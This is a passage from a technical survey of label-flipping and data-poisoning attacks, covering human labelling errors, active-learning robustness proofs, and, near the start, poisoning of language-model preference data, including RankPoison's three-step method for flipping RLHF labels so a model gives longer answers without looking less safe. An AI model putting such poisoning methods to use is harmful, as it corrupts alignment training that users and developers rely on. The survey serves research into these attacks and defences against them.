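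Which pairs have the widest gaps also depends on the model used to measure them. The top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, and those for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with either. An attacker who ranks pairs with the wrong model may lose most of his advantage. It is unclear whether people would find the same pairs easy, since the gaps measure a model's preferences and not agreement among labellers.

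The available evidence suggests the opposite for RLHF with a separate reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that choosing the pairs with the largest reward gaps did not make the attack more efficient in Rando and Tramèr's earlier backdoor experiments with PPO. Pathmanathan's group suspects that the two training stages provide some protection, but did not test this explanation.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, deliberately avoid wide gaps. Their attacker wants longer answers, which cost users more, without making the model noticeably less safe. His method, RankPoison, has three steps:

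1. Keep only pairs in which the labeller preferred the shorter answer.
2. Of these, keep pairs with small gaps on a clean reward model, up to 25% of the training data.
3. Flip those with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the data.

The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73.1% of test prompts, compared with 57.1% when the attacker skipped the last two steps and flipped random pairs from the first step. RankPoison also did less damage to safety than random flips. Its model gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time, compared with 13.7% after random flips and 7.4% without an attack.

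The pairs that RankPoison flips are hard to judge by safety but easy to judge by length. This fits the ranking for linear learners, where a flip helps the attacker if it pushes the learner in the direction he wants. Comparing RankPoison with random flips can't show how much the small gaps contributed, because the two attacks also differ in how they select for length. Random flips made the finished model more harmful, but RankPoison lowered the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer slightly more, from 69.9% to 69.0%.

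In other studies, the attacker's goal determines which pairs are flipped. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) flips pairs on a chosen topic so that the reward model learns wrong preferences on that topic. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the minimum cost of steering a reward model to the attacker's target by flipping labels. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu et al., 2024) found that several leading defences against other kinds of poisoning had, at best, limited success against attacks on preference data.

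Evidence that wide-gap pairs are more damaging targets therefore comes mainly from DPO, where the largest effect depended on a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared wide-gap pairs with randomly selected pairs, but not with narrow-gap ones. No study seems to have flipped equal numbers of wide-gap, narrow-gap and random pairs, without a trigger, under both DPO and a separate reward model. In 2025, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* still listed attacks that only flip preference labels as future work.

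## Observed errors of human labellers

Labellers who mean no harm still get many labels wrong, mostly by confusing classes that look alike. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Three workers labelled each image, compared with one per image for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

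Other researchers audit labels already in use. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used trained models to flag suspicious labels in ten data sets, then asked five workers about each flagged example, or about each of a sample of them in the largest sets. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

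| Labels | Share wrong |
| --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17–18% |
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker, 100 classes | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker, 20 broader groups | 25.6% |
| MNIST test set, published labels | at least 0.15% |
| IMDB film reviews, published labels | at least 2.9% |
| ImageNet validation set, 2021 audit | at least 5.8% |
| ImageNet validation set, 2026 relabelling | about 12% |

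The two ImageNet figures differ partly because the 2021 audit examined only the labels that did not match a model's predictions. This kind of audit can't find a labeller's mistake that the model has also learned to make.

In object detection, where labellers draw a box around each object, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found many missing boxes but few wrong classes.

### Errors gather on similar and ambiguous images

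In CIFAR-10, workers confused trucks and cars at a rate of about 25–30%, far more often than most other pairs. In CIFAR-100, they mistook snakes and worms for each other about 20% of the time. Most CIFAR-100 classes had fewer than four common wrong labels. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, workers chose one wrong label more often than the correct one. Some of the "errors" are defensible, such as labelling a picture of a man holding a flatfish "man" when the official label is "flatfish".

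The errors are also concentrated on particular images. If the three CIFAR-10 workers had made mistakes independently, all three would have been right on 0.828 × 0.819 × 0.824 = 55.8% of the images. They were all right on 59.8%, about 2,000 more images. All three chose the same wrong label for only 0.48%, about 240 images, and in some of those cases the official label may be wrong.

Collecting more votes per image removes most labelling errors. Guo (2026) reports in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that when about 50 people voted on each CIFAR-10 test image, the most common vote contradicted the official label on 0.8% of images. A typical wrong label on these images is therefore one that a minority of voters chose.

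Wei and colleagues also tested whether errors depend only on the class. They sorted the images of each class into five clusters of similar images and counted which wrong labels each cluster received. The wrong labels differed between clusters far more than chance would allow, so label flips that depend only on the class do not fully describe human error. This agrees with the premise of *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) that ambiguous examples receive more wrong labels than easy ones.

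To measure how much this concentration harms learning, Wei and colleagues generated artificial errors that confused classes at the same rates as the human errors but fell on random images within each class. They then trained the same kind of network on each set of labels.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Test accuracy, human errors | Test accuracy, same confusions on random images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
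| CIFAR-10, official | – | 92.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10, majority of three | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the human errors lowered accuracy by four to nine percentage points more than the same number of random ones. In the SVM experiments, nearest-first flips largely cancelled each other out and usually did less harm than random flips. Workers, by contrast, tend to give similar images the same wrong label, so a mislabelled image has mislabelled neighbours, much as in a coordinated attack.

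The extra drop in accuracy depends on the data and the training method. On CIFAR-100 it was only 1.2 points. On CIFAR-10 it never exceeded half a point with DivideMix, a method that picks out examples with suspicious labels and learns from them without relying on those labels.

### Wrong labels on easy examples

*A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) cites four main causes of labelling errors: insufficient information, lack of expertise, slips and subjectivity. Insufficient information and subjectivity mainly affect ambiguous examples, but slips can happen on any example, and an untrained labeller can mislabel an image that an expert finds obvious.

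*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the causes in an equation. The error of labeller i on item j in session t is

ε = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ,

where β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the labeller's stable tendency and σ is situational noise, such as a careless click. Averaging over many labellers removes most of σ and the individual differences in ρ. If all labellers make the same mistake about an item, however, no vote can remove it. In this equation such a mistake would be counted as part of β, so it would look like difficulty even if every labeller was certain.

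ImageNet has many errors of this kind. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) traces them to how its makers collected labels. Software gave each image a provisional label based on the text or category at its source, and workers only had to confirm that the named object was present, without being offered an alternative label.

As a result, many images labelled "tiger cat", a striped domestic cat, show tigers. Kisel and colleagues estimate, from the predictions of a model called OpenCLIP, that nearly a quarter of the training images in that class do. The same model recognised 99.2% of the images in the separate "tiger" class as tigers. Measured by model confidence, these mislabelled tigers are easy examples, so they are similar to the far flips in the attack experiments.

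Shared false beliefs probably explain two other cases. All the validation images in the "canoe" class show kayaks, which many people also call canoes. In the "black-footed ferret" class, an expert found that one image in 50 showed the right species and 80% showed domestic ferrets. According to Kisel and colleagues, Luccioni and Rolnick's *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reported similar results for this class. Non-experts may readily confirm "ferret", so images that count as easy because labellers agree on them can still have the wrong label.

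Labellers can mislabel a whole class when its definition gets lost, as happened with ImageNet's "sunglass" class. WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its classes, defines a sunglass as a lens for focusing sunlight to start a fire, but the labelled images show ordinary sunglasses, which already have their own class. Careful relabelling doesn't remove this risk. Volkov and colleagues gave their annotators a shared table of class definitions, and they warn that a mistake in the table would spread to every image in the affected class.

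A labeller may also have a stake in the outcome. In one documented but hostile case, spammers marked masses of spam as "not spam" in Gmail. The CIFAR workers had a reason to hurry but none to prefer a particular label, since they earned three cents for each batch of images, plus a bonus for doing more batches than average.

Models used as labellers can share blind spots too. Guo had two vision–language models check a sample of labels from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong. They marked 4.0% of the labels as wrong, whereas a human annotator who could not see the labels put the figure at 10%. The models were checking existing labels, so this is only indirect evidence about labels that models produce. Models can also correct people. When GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators on a set of hard ImageNet images, the annotators accepted or incorporated its answer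 about half the time.

It is hard to say how often errors fall on easy examples. Northcutt's workers confirmed 2,916 label errors in ImageNet, and for 1,428 of them (49%), a majority of the five workers agreed on the same alternative label. In CIFAR-10, a majority agreed for 18 of 54 errors. Most people could classify these images once offered the right answer. These shares may overstate how often wrong labels in general fall on easy examples, because the audit looked for labels that differed from a model's predictions.

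We can't tell from these counts which labels an attacker would flip. People make fewer mistakes on easy images, but that has no bearing on how much damage those mistakes do. An attacker can choose labels for their effect on the learner, including labels that honest workers almost never get wrong. He could also imitate natural errors, which would make his flips harder to notice and, judging by the CIFAR-10 results, might do more harm than random flips.

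### The dispute over systematic errors

Researchers disagree about how much wrong labels matter, particularly when people rate the outputs of language models, because raters may share predictable biases. Those who think the danger is overstated often cite *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), in which Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added up to 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled handwritten digit in MNIST. A convolutional network trained on this mixture still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. With 10 random labels for each correct one, a large network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

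The other side replies that this works only while the correct label remains the most common one for each kind of input. The digit experiment met that condition, even though wrong labels far outnumbered correct ones. Each image had one correct label and 100 random ones, spread evenly over the ten digits. On average, that gave 11 labels for the correct digit and 10 for each of the nine wrong digits, and the one extra correct label was enough for the model to learn the right answer.

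Rolnick and colleagues tested this condition using 20 noisy labels for each clean one. They gradually shifted the noise towards particular wrong digits, until the most common wrong label was as frequent as the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two were nearly tied, then fell. This partly supports both sides, because a strong bias towards one wrong answer did little harm, but only while the correct answer kept a small lead.

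The experiment also had plenty of data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels with 10 random labels per clean label, and about 10,000 with 50. The type of model also mattered, since a simple perceptron reached only 40% accuracy at the highest noise level. The noise could depend on the digit but not on the individual image, so every style of writing a given digit had the same chance of a wrong label. Rolnick and colleagues state that they assumed a random process, not an adversary.

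Human labellers sometimes give a class one particular wrong label more often than the right one, as the CIFAR-100 workers did with pine trees, shrews and streetcars. In ImageNet, if the "tiger" and "tiger cat" classes are about the same size, tigers labelled "tiger" outnumber those labelled "tiger cat" by about four to one, so a network can still learn the right answer. But domestic ferrets have no class of their own, and their most common label in the validation set is "black-footed ferret". A network trained on similar labels would learn that answer, and the benchmark would count it as correct.

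Models trained on ImageNet do seem to have learned some of its errors. Volkov and colleagues scored models against the new labels, and compared images whose original label was right with images whose original label was wrong. For images with a single correct label, the results for two of the models were:

| Model | Original label right | Original label wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet labels | 96.9% | 35.6% |
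| GPT-5.4, a general multimodal model | 80.9% | 46.1% |

EVA-02 scores 16 points higher than GPT-5.4 on images whose original labels were right, and more than 10 points lower on images whose original labels were wrong. Its overall scores imply that it repeats the wrong original label on at least a third of the mislabelled images, including those with several correct labels. Ordinary confusion between similar classes may explain some of these repeats, but it wouldn't by itself explain why GPT-5.4 does better on the mislabelled images and worse on the rest.

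Larger networks are not necessarily safer. Northcutt and colleagues found that on mislabelled test images, larger networks matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. They attribute this to larger networks learning systematic labelling errors better.

In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, published in 2023, a small model supplied all the labels for training larger ones. The larger models generally became more accurate than the small model, and the larger they were, the fewer of its mistakes they copied. People who consider systematic errors manageable take this as support for their view.

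Sceptics point to the mistakes that remain. By one rough reading of the charts for language tasks, the weak teacher was right on 60% of yes-or-no questions. A mid-sized student agreed with it on about 90% of those and on about 70% of the questions the teacher got wrong. The student was therefore right on 66% of all questions (54% where the teacher was also right and 12% where the teacher was wrong). It was wrong on the other 34%, including 28% where it gave the same wrong answer as the teacher.

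The student may not have learned all 28 points from the teacher. Some questions are hard for both models, and the student might have given the same wrong answers even if it had been trained on correct labels. Comparing it with an identical model trained on correct labels would give a fair estimate.

A further test in the same work is more favourable to the sceptics. The student copied the teacher's errors much more when they were easy for it to predict. Labelling every kayak "canoe" is an error of this kind, so a stronger model trained on such labels would probably learn it too.

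## Proofs that querying near the boundary limits the damage

A learner that trains on every label it receives takes in all of these errors, while one that requests labels only near its current boundary does not receive the wrong labels farther out. Awasthi and colleagues proved that this can limit the damage even when an attacker chooses the errors. Their algorithm fits a linear classifier several times, each time to examples from a narrower band around the current boundary.

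### Why a single fit fails

The simplest alternative is one hinge-loss fit to all the data, but an attacker who can plant examples can ruin it with a small number of them. Suppose every message has 10,000 inputs, each drawn from the standard normal distribution. A typical message then has length 100, the square root of 10,000, but its average distance from the true boundary is only 0.8, because that distance depends on a single direction. The attacker plants messages at distance 100 on the spam side and labels them "good", so each one pushes the learned weights in the direction opposite to the true weights. These messages also have length 100, so a limit on length would not exclude them. Against the averaging learner, which matches a hinge-loss learner with a strong penalty, each planted message cancels about 125 genuine ones, so the signal vanishes when planted messages make up 0.8% of the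 data.

According to Awasthi and colleagues, a single hinge-loss fit can tolerate a noise rate on the order of ε²/√d, where ε is the target error and d is the number of inputs. More inputs make the attack easier because messages get longer while their distances from the boundary stay the same.

An attacker who only flips labels does less harm, but a single fit can still go wrong. *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) studies logistic regression when a fraction η of the labels is wrong ("halfspace" is another name for a linear classifier). It constructs data for which logistic regression's error is of order √η, so cutting the wrong labels a hundredfold cuts the error only tenfold. The wrong labels sit in two small patches about 0.7 from the true boundary. A lopsided strip of correctly labelled examples beside the boundary pulls the classifier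 in the same direction as the wrong labels. The constant in the proof is small, so the proven error, √η/(60π), exceeds η only when η is below about 0.003%.

To repair this, Ji and colleagues propose fitting once more with the hinge loss, starting from the logistic solution and searching only a restricted set of weights. This reduces the error to order η log(1/η). Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm also refines a rough answer, but over many rounds, each using only the examples that matter for the next refinement.

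### The algorithm, round by round

The learner starts with a weight vector w₀ at an acute angle to the true one, w*, an assumption that Awasthi and colleagues show costs nothing. In each round it does the following:

1. It draws unlabelled messages and discards those outside the band around its current boundary. The width of the band, b, shrinks by a constant factor from one round to the next. (The first round has no band and draws labels from all the data.)
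2. It requests labels for the messages inside the band.
3. It minimises a rescaled hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)/τ), on those labels, with τ proportional to b.
4. During this search, it considers only weight vectors within a distance r of the current one. This limit shrinks along with the band.
5. It scales the result to length 1 and uses it as the current weight vector in the next round.

If each round halves the bound on the error, seven rounds bring it below 1%.

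Rescaling keeps the hinge loss informative in a narrow band. A message 0.02 from the boundary has an ordinary hinge loss of 0.98 on the right side and 1.02 on the wrong side, so classifying it correctly barely reduces the loss. Rescaling with τ = 0.005 changes these losses to 0 and 5. The true classifier then has a small total loss in the band, because its loss is nonzero only for the few messages within τ of its own boundary.

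The limit on movement restricts the loss that a wrong label can cause. A message in the band is close to the current boundary but may lie far along it, so if the weights could turn freely, w·x could become very large. For weights within r of the current ones, the typical size of w·x in the band is only about √(r² + b²). Both that size and τ are proportional to the width of the band, so their ratio stays the same from round to round. The proof can therefore bound the difference between the loss on the received labels and the loss on the correct labels by a constant times the square root of the share of wrong labels in the band. This bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs. A cruder argument that uses the largest possible loss instead of the typical one gives a tolerance of only about ε/√d.

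Malicious noise requires another step, since an attacker who can plant messages can put a mislabelled one close to the true boundary but so far along it that its loss outweighs that of many genuine messages. Before requesting labels, the learner therefore gives each message in the band a weight between 0 and 1. The weights have to meet two conditions:

- Their average must be close to 1, so the learner keeps most of the data.
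- For every weight vector w that the learner may move to, the weighted average of (w·x)² must stay below a fixed multiple of r² + b².

Giving every genuine message weight 1 and every planted one weight 0 would meet both conditions, so a solution exists. The learner can't tell the two kinds apart, but any weights that meet the conditions will work. It finds them by repeatedly looking for a direction in which the weighted data are too spread out. It then randomly picks messages to have labelled, with probability proportional to their weights.

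Awasthi and colleagues call this soft outlier removal, because it reduces the influence of suspicious messages instead of deleting them. Earlier methods checked the spread in every direction, but this one checks only directions close to the current weights. Genuine messages in the band vary very little in those directions, so planted messages are easier to detect. Shen's reweighted hinge loss uses the same kind of message weights, but computes them once for all the data.

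### Why little error remains outside the band

Ignoring labels outside the band is safe only if the classifiers still under consideration rarely make mistakes there. Let α be the angle, in radians, between the current boundary and the true one. The current classifier is wrong about the messages between the two boundaries. If such a message is at distance t from the current boundary, it must also be at least t/tan(α) from where the boundaries cross, measured along the current one. When α is small, this distance is large, and log-concave data are rare that far out.

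On Gaussian data, 79% of the current classifier's mistakes lie within a distance α of its boundary, 98% within 2α and 99.9% within 3α, where α is the angle in radians between its boundary and the correct one. If its error is 2%, for example, α is 3.6 degrees (0.063 radians). A band extending 2α to each side of the boundary then holds 10% of all messages and 98% of the mistakes, so labels on the other 90% of messages could reveal only the remaining 2% of mistakes.

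The learner doesn't have to be very accurate inside the band either. In this example, the current classifier is wrong about roughly 20% of the messages in the band. The new classifier can be wrong about 9% of them and still halve the overall error to 1%, provided it turns by no more than α. Awasthi and colleagues' proof applies the same reasoning to every log-concave distribution. It uses a lemma of Balcan and Long (2013), which shows that if the band's width is a large enough multiple of α, the mistakes outside it are as small a fraction of α as the proof requires. Mistakes outside the band may make up half of the error allowed in each round, and mistakes inside it add little to the overall error because the band contains a small share of the data.

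Easy examples that lie on the learner's current boundary are mainly a problem in the early rounds, when that boundary is still inaccurate. Once the angle between the learner's boundary and the true one is small, few messages can be close to the learner's boundary but far from the true one.

### Guarantees and costs

The main theorem is that if the noise rate η is below Cε, for some constant C, the algorithm finds a classifier with error at most ε in polynomial time, with high probability. This holds for adversarial label noise and, with soft outlier removal, for malicious noise. Kearns and Li's limit for malicious noise is also of order ε, so no algorithm could improve on this tolerance by more than a constant factor. The theorem doesn't give a usable value for C, so an operator can't use it to calculate how many false reports a filter would withstand.

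It also makes two assumptions about the data:

- The messages follow a log-concave distribution, centred on the origin, with the same spread in every direction.
- The true boundary passes through the origin.

Awasthi and colleagues compare their algorithm with earlier ones from Kalai and colleagues (2005) and Klivans and colleagues (2009), most of which tolerate far less noise. The last column of the table is calculated with ε at 1%, d at 10,000 and every unknown constant at 1, so it shows only how strongly each bound depends on ε and d.

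| Data and type of noise | Algorithm | Tolerated noise rate, up to a constant | Corrupted examples per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, malicious | Kalai and colleagues | ε/d^(1/4) | 1,000 |
| Uniform, malicious | Klivans and colleagues | ε²/log(d/ε) | 7 |
| Uniform, adversarial labels | Kalai and colleagues | ε/√log(1/ε) | 4,700 |
| Log-concave, malicious | Single hinge-loss fit | ε²/√d | 1 |
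| Log-concave, malicious | Klivans and colleagues | ε³/log²(d/ε) | 0.005 |
| Log-concave, adversarial labels | Klivans and colleagues | ε³/log(1/ε) | 0.2 |
| All of these | Awasthi and colleagues | ε | 10,000 |

The improvement is small for label flips on uniform data, where the earlier tolerance was already close to ε. It is largest for log-concave data, where cutting the target error tenfold used to reduce the tolerated noise about a thousandfold and now reduces it tenfold.

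The number of labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε), where ε is the target error. According to Awasthi and colleagues, a more careful analysis by Hanneke shows that the algorithm needs about d log(1/ε) labels, apart from minor terms, while a passive learner needs on the order of d/ε. Lowering the target error from 1% to 0.1% therefore multiplies the passive learner's labels by ten and the active learner's by about one and a half. However, the active learner must search through many more unlabelled messages, about 100 for every label it requests when the band holds 1% of the mail.

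A passive learner could get the same protection by running the algorithm on already labelled data and ignoring the labels outside the band. The robustness therefore comes from not training on those labels, and querying avoids the need to collect them. The bounded loss of Diakonikolas and colleagues also discounts examples far from the boundary. It achieves the same order of error without rounds, but its guarantee needs on the order of d/ε⁴ labelled examples.

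These savings are possible because the algorithm guarantees an error within a constant factor of the noise rate, rather than the lowest possible error. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof by Kääriäinen that coming within ε of the lowest possible error can take on the order of 1/ε² labels, however the learner chooses its queries. The proof uses a single kind of message whose label is "spam" with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. At ε = 1%, telling the two cases apart takes around 10,000 labels. According to the same work, the large savings are possible again if the classifier may decline to classify some inputs.

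### What happens when the flips move into the band

An attacker who flips only the labels of blatant messages achieves little against this learner. If he flips 50 of 10,000 labels, about one label in every 200 will be wrong in the first round, and almost none in later rounds.

But the attacker can flip the labels of messages close to the true boundary, where the bands gather as the learner improves. He only needs to know roughly where that boundary lies, not what the learner will query. Once the band holds 2% of the data, or 200 messages, his 50 flips make a quarter of its labels wrong. The table shows how the same 50 flips corrupt a growing share of the band's labels on Gaussian data, when the band extends 2α to each side and contains 98% of the current mistakes.

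| Current error | Share of messages in the band | Share of the band's labels that 50 flips make wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 47% | 1% |
| 5% | 25% | 2% |
| 2% | 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.4% | 2% | 25% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 50% |

In the last row, the attacker can make the labels in the band no more informative than coin flips, so the learner can't improve further by querying there.

This concentration is why the tolerated noise rate has to shrink with the target error. To reach an error of ε, the learner has to work in a band whose share of the data is proportional to ε. The attacker can make a fraction η/(band's share) of the labels in that band wrong. The learner can make progress only while this fraction stays below some constant, so η must be less than a constant times ε. Awasthi and colleagues' proof divides by the band's share of the data in the same way, both for flipped labels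 and for planted messages.

We can work out the constant for an idealised learner that has unlimited Gaussian data and minimises the number of mistakes inside each band. To halve its error, it can misclassify at most about 9% of the messages in the band. Its error there can be twice the share of wrong labels, so it tolerates about 4.6% wrong labels. The band's share of all messages is ten times the new target error, so the learner tolerates a budget of about 0.46ε. This is just below 0.5ε, the most that the 2η limit allows any deterministic classifier. Choosing examples near the boundary therefore stays within the limits for passive learning. Its benefit is that an efficient learner with a convex loss can reach the same order of error as a counting learner.

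The tolerance doesn't have to shrink when the attacker can't concentrate his flips. Under random flips at 5%, or Massart noise with a cap of 5%, at most about 5% of the labels in any band are wrong, however narrow the band. When the data are uniform on a sphere, later algorithms that Awasthi and colleagues describe can bring the error as close as desired to the lowest possible under Massart noise with any fixed cap below one half.

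Shen assumes a few large clusters with a gap between the classes, so there are no genuine messages near the true boundary for the attacker to mislabel. Shen's proof requires a wider gap for a smaller target error, but Shen believes that running the reweighted learner inside Awasthi and colleagues' rounds, with a fixed target error in each, could remove that requirement.

An attacker facing a single convex fit gains by flipping messages far from the true boundary, but against this algorithm he should flip messages close to it, again choosing them so that their effects don't cancel. An operator who suspects a budget of 0.5% should not keep narrowing the band in pursuit of an error of 0.1%, since the attacker may control most of the labels requested in the last rounds. This all assumes that the early rounds point the learner in roughly the right direction, and an attacker who can corrupt the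 answers to its first queries may be able to prevent that.

### Boundaries away from the origin

A boundary through the origin of centred, symmetric data splits the messages evenly, but real classes are often unbalanced. If 1% of messages are spam and the data are Gaussian, the boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. Adding a constant input to every message would make the boundary pass through the origin, but the data would no longer be log-concave with equal spread in every direction, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

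Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Testable Learning of General Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, explain why the band method has trouble here. Unless the learner already has nearly the right direction, bands near the centre contain too few of its mistakes to learn from. Bands farther out contain so little data that an attacker can fill them with wrong labels.

*Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (Zheng, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm that overcomes this for all log-concave data, with an error of at most a constant times the noise rate plus any chosen ε. The algorithm first finds a region in which the rare class is no longer rare. Suppose that region holds 4% of all messages, including most of the spam, and the attacker can flip 0.1% of all labels. If he puts every flip in the region, 2.5% of its labels are wrong. If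 a classifier's error in the region is three times that, or 7.5%, its mistakes there affect only 0.3% of all messages. The noise rate is 25 times higher in the region than overall, but the region holds only a twenty-fifth of the messages, so these mistakes still amount to three times the overall noise rate. Zheng also proves that a classifier that is accurate enough in the region can't be much worse elsewhere, so the learner can use it for all messages.

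Zheng's learner uses ordinary labelled samples, so it doesn't save labels. For boundaries away from the origin, large savings may not be possible, even when every label is correct. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) shows that on Gaussian data an active learner needs about d/p labels, up to logarithmic factors, where p is the share of the rare class. It can need fewer only if its pool of unlabelled messages is exponentially large in d.

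With p = 1% and d = 1,000, the learner needs around 100 labels to find the first spam message. In 1,000 dimensions, two random messages are nearly perpendicular, so the first spam message barely helps it find the second. It has to find roughly 1,000 of them, which takes about 100,000 labels, before their average points clearly towards the rest. A passive learner needs a similar number of labels to reach an error close to p.

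The lower bound doesn't apply if the learner can make membership queries, which ask for the labels of inputs it has made up. The same work gives an efficient algorithm that needs about 1/p queries to find the rare class and then a number proportional to d, ignoring logarithmic factors. It withstands adversarial labels, with an error of a constant times the noise rate, plus ε. The search is unnecessary if the learner already has a few random examples of the rare class, which a spam filter's operator could take from an archive of confirmed spam. In practice, though, a labeller may not be able to judge an invented list of word counts.

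A large enough pool can stand in for made-up inputs, because it will contain a real message close to almost any input the learner might invent. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, proves that for boundaries through the origin, the number of labels then depends only on the number of inputs, the target error and the permitted probability of failure. It grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, and the result needs no assumption of log-concavity. The data have to meet two conditions:

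- No hyperplane through the origin may contain a positive share of the messages.
- Every range of directions, together with its mirror image, must contain some messages.

If either condition fails, then for some data an active learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, however large its pool. A spam filter based on word counts breaks the first condition, since every message without a given word lies on the hyperplane where that word's count is zero. Sharma's results assume correct labels and ignore computing time, so they concern how many labels a learner must query and give no guarantee against an attacker.

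### When the data don't fit the assumptions

The guarantee for ignoring labels outside the band depends on the shape of the data. Suppose again that the current boundary is off by 3.6 degrees and the band extends 0.126 to each side. A campaign of near-identical spam messages could lie on the spam side of the true boundary, 0.1 from it and 10 along it from where the two boundaries cross. The campaign may then be on the wrong side of the current boundary and 0.53 from it, well outside the band. The learner would let the whole campaign through and never request a label that would reveal the mistake. Gaussian data contain practically no messages that far along the boundary, but real mail can contain thousands of copies of such a message.

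Heavier tails also increase the number of labels needed. Sharma studies a family of distributions with a parameter s, where s = 0 means log-concave and more negative values allow heavier tails. With n inputs (at least three) and a pool whose size is fixed in advance, the number of labels is guaranteed to stay polylogarithmic in 1/ε only if s is greater than −1/(n + 1). At −1/n or below, it can be as large as 1/ε. With 100 inputs, both thresholds are about −0.01, so the guarantee allows only a slight departure from log-concavity. Sharma notes that the efficient, noise-tolerant algorithms of Balcan and Zhang (2017) cover an even narrower range, down to −1/(2n + 3), or about −0.005.

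Without any assumption about the data, adversarial label noise makes it computationally intractable to find a classifier even slightly better than guessing. An operator can, however, check the data before trusting the result. In testable learning, which Diakonikolas and colleagues studied in 2024, the algorithm either rejects the data or returns a classifier. It must accept Gaussian inputs with high probability, and if it accepts, the error bound must hold with high probability even if the inputs are not Gaussian. The algorithm therefore checks only the properties used in its proof, such as the spread of the data.

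Earlier testable learners for boundaries through the origin achieve an error of a constant times the noise rate. For boundaries anywhere, the 2024 algorithm is the first efficient one whose error bound doesn't grow with the number of inputs. However, its bound is a constant times the square root of the noise rate, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 0.5% of the labels wrong and all constants set to 1, the bound is about 7%.

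## Proofs about an attacker who corrupts the answers to queries

The band method draws many labels in each round, and its guarantees assume that the attacker can't choose which round his wrong labels appear in. But an attacker who answers the learner's queries can use his whole budget at the start. This helps him a lot against binary search, which finds a threshold with very few labels.

### One wrong answer in a binary search

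Suppose each message has a suspicion score, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every message scoring 0.3 or more is spam. The learner knows that a threshold exists but not where it is. It requests the label of a message at 0.5, discards the half of the interval that the answer rules out, and repeats from the middle of the remaining half. Ten correct answers locate the threshold to within 0.001.

The correct first answer is "spam". If the attacker changes it to "good", the learner places the threshold above 0.5 and queries 0.75, then 0.625, then 0.5625. The attacker doesn't need to change any more answers, because the truthful answer to each of these queries is "spam", which moves the search closer to 0.5. The learner settles there and lets through all the spam between 0.3 and 0.5, an error of 20%. With a true threshold of 0.05, the same flip causes an error of 45%.

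The attacker could instead wait and flip a later answer. With the true threshold at 0.3, the results are:

| Answer flipped | Score of the message, and final threshold | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.5 | 20% |
| Second | 0.25 | 5% |
| Third | 0.375 | 7.5% |
| Fourth | 0.3125 | 1.25% |
| Fifth | 0.28125 | 1.9% |

The search always ends at the flipped message, so the error equals that message's distance from the true threshold. The attacker therefore gains most from flipping an easy example. He has to do it early, because if the earlier answers were correct, the k-th query lies within 2⁻ᵏ of the true threshold, and the learner soon asks only about hard examples. The message at 0.5 is a good target because it lies on the learner's first boundary but far from the true one.

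The same flip has no effect on a passive counting learner with 1,000 random labels, since moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 would avoid one mistake and cause about 200. This comparison favours the passive learner, because one flip corrupts a tenth of the search's labels but only a thousandth of the passive learner's. But even with a tenth of its labels wrong, a passive counting learner with plenty of data has an error of at most 20%, while the search's error can reach 45%.

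The learner could ask about three neighbouring messages at each step and follow the majority. This withstands one flip but triples the number of labels, and an attacker with two flips can use both to reverse the majority on the first step. The learner could instead check a conclusion later, which takes fewer labels. A single label from between 0.3 and 0.5 would expose the mistake, but the learner never requests one because the search has permanently ruled out that half.

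### Measuring corruption in a stream

Chen and colleagues study this problem for any finite set of candidate classifiers and a stream of n messages. Let p(x) be the probability that message x gets the label "spam" without an attack, and pₜ(x) the probability after the attacker's change in round t. The corruption in that round is the largest change he makes for any possible message,

cₜ = maxₓ |pₜ(x) − p(x)|,

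and the total corruption C is the sum over all rounds. The learner doesn't know C or when the corruption will occur.

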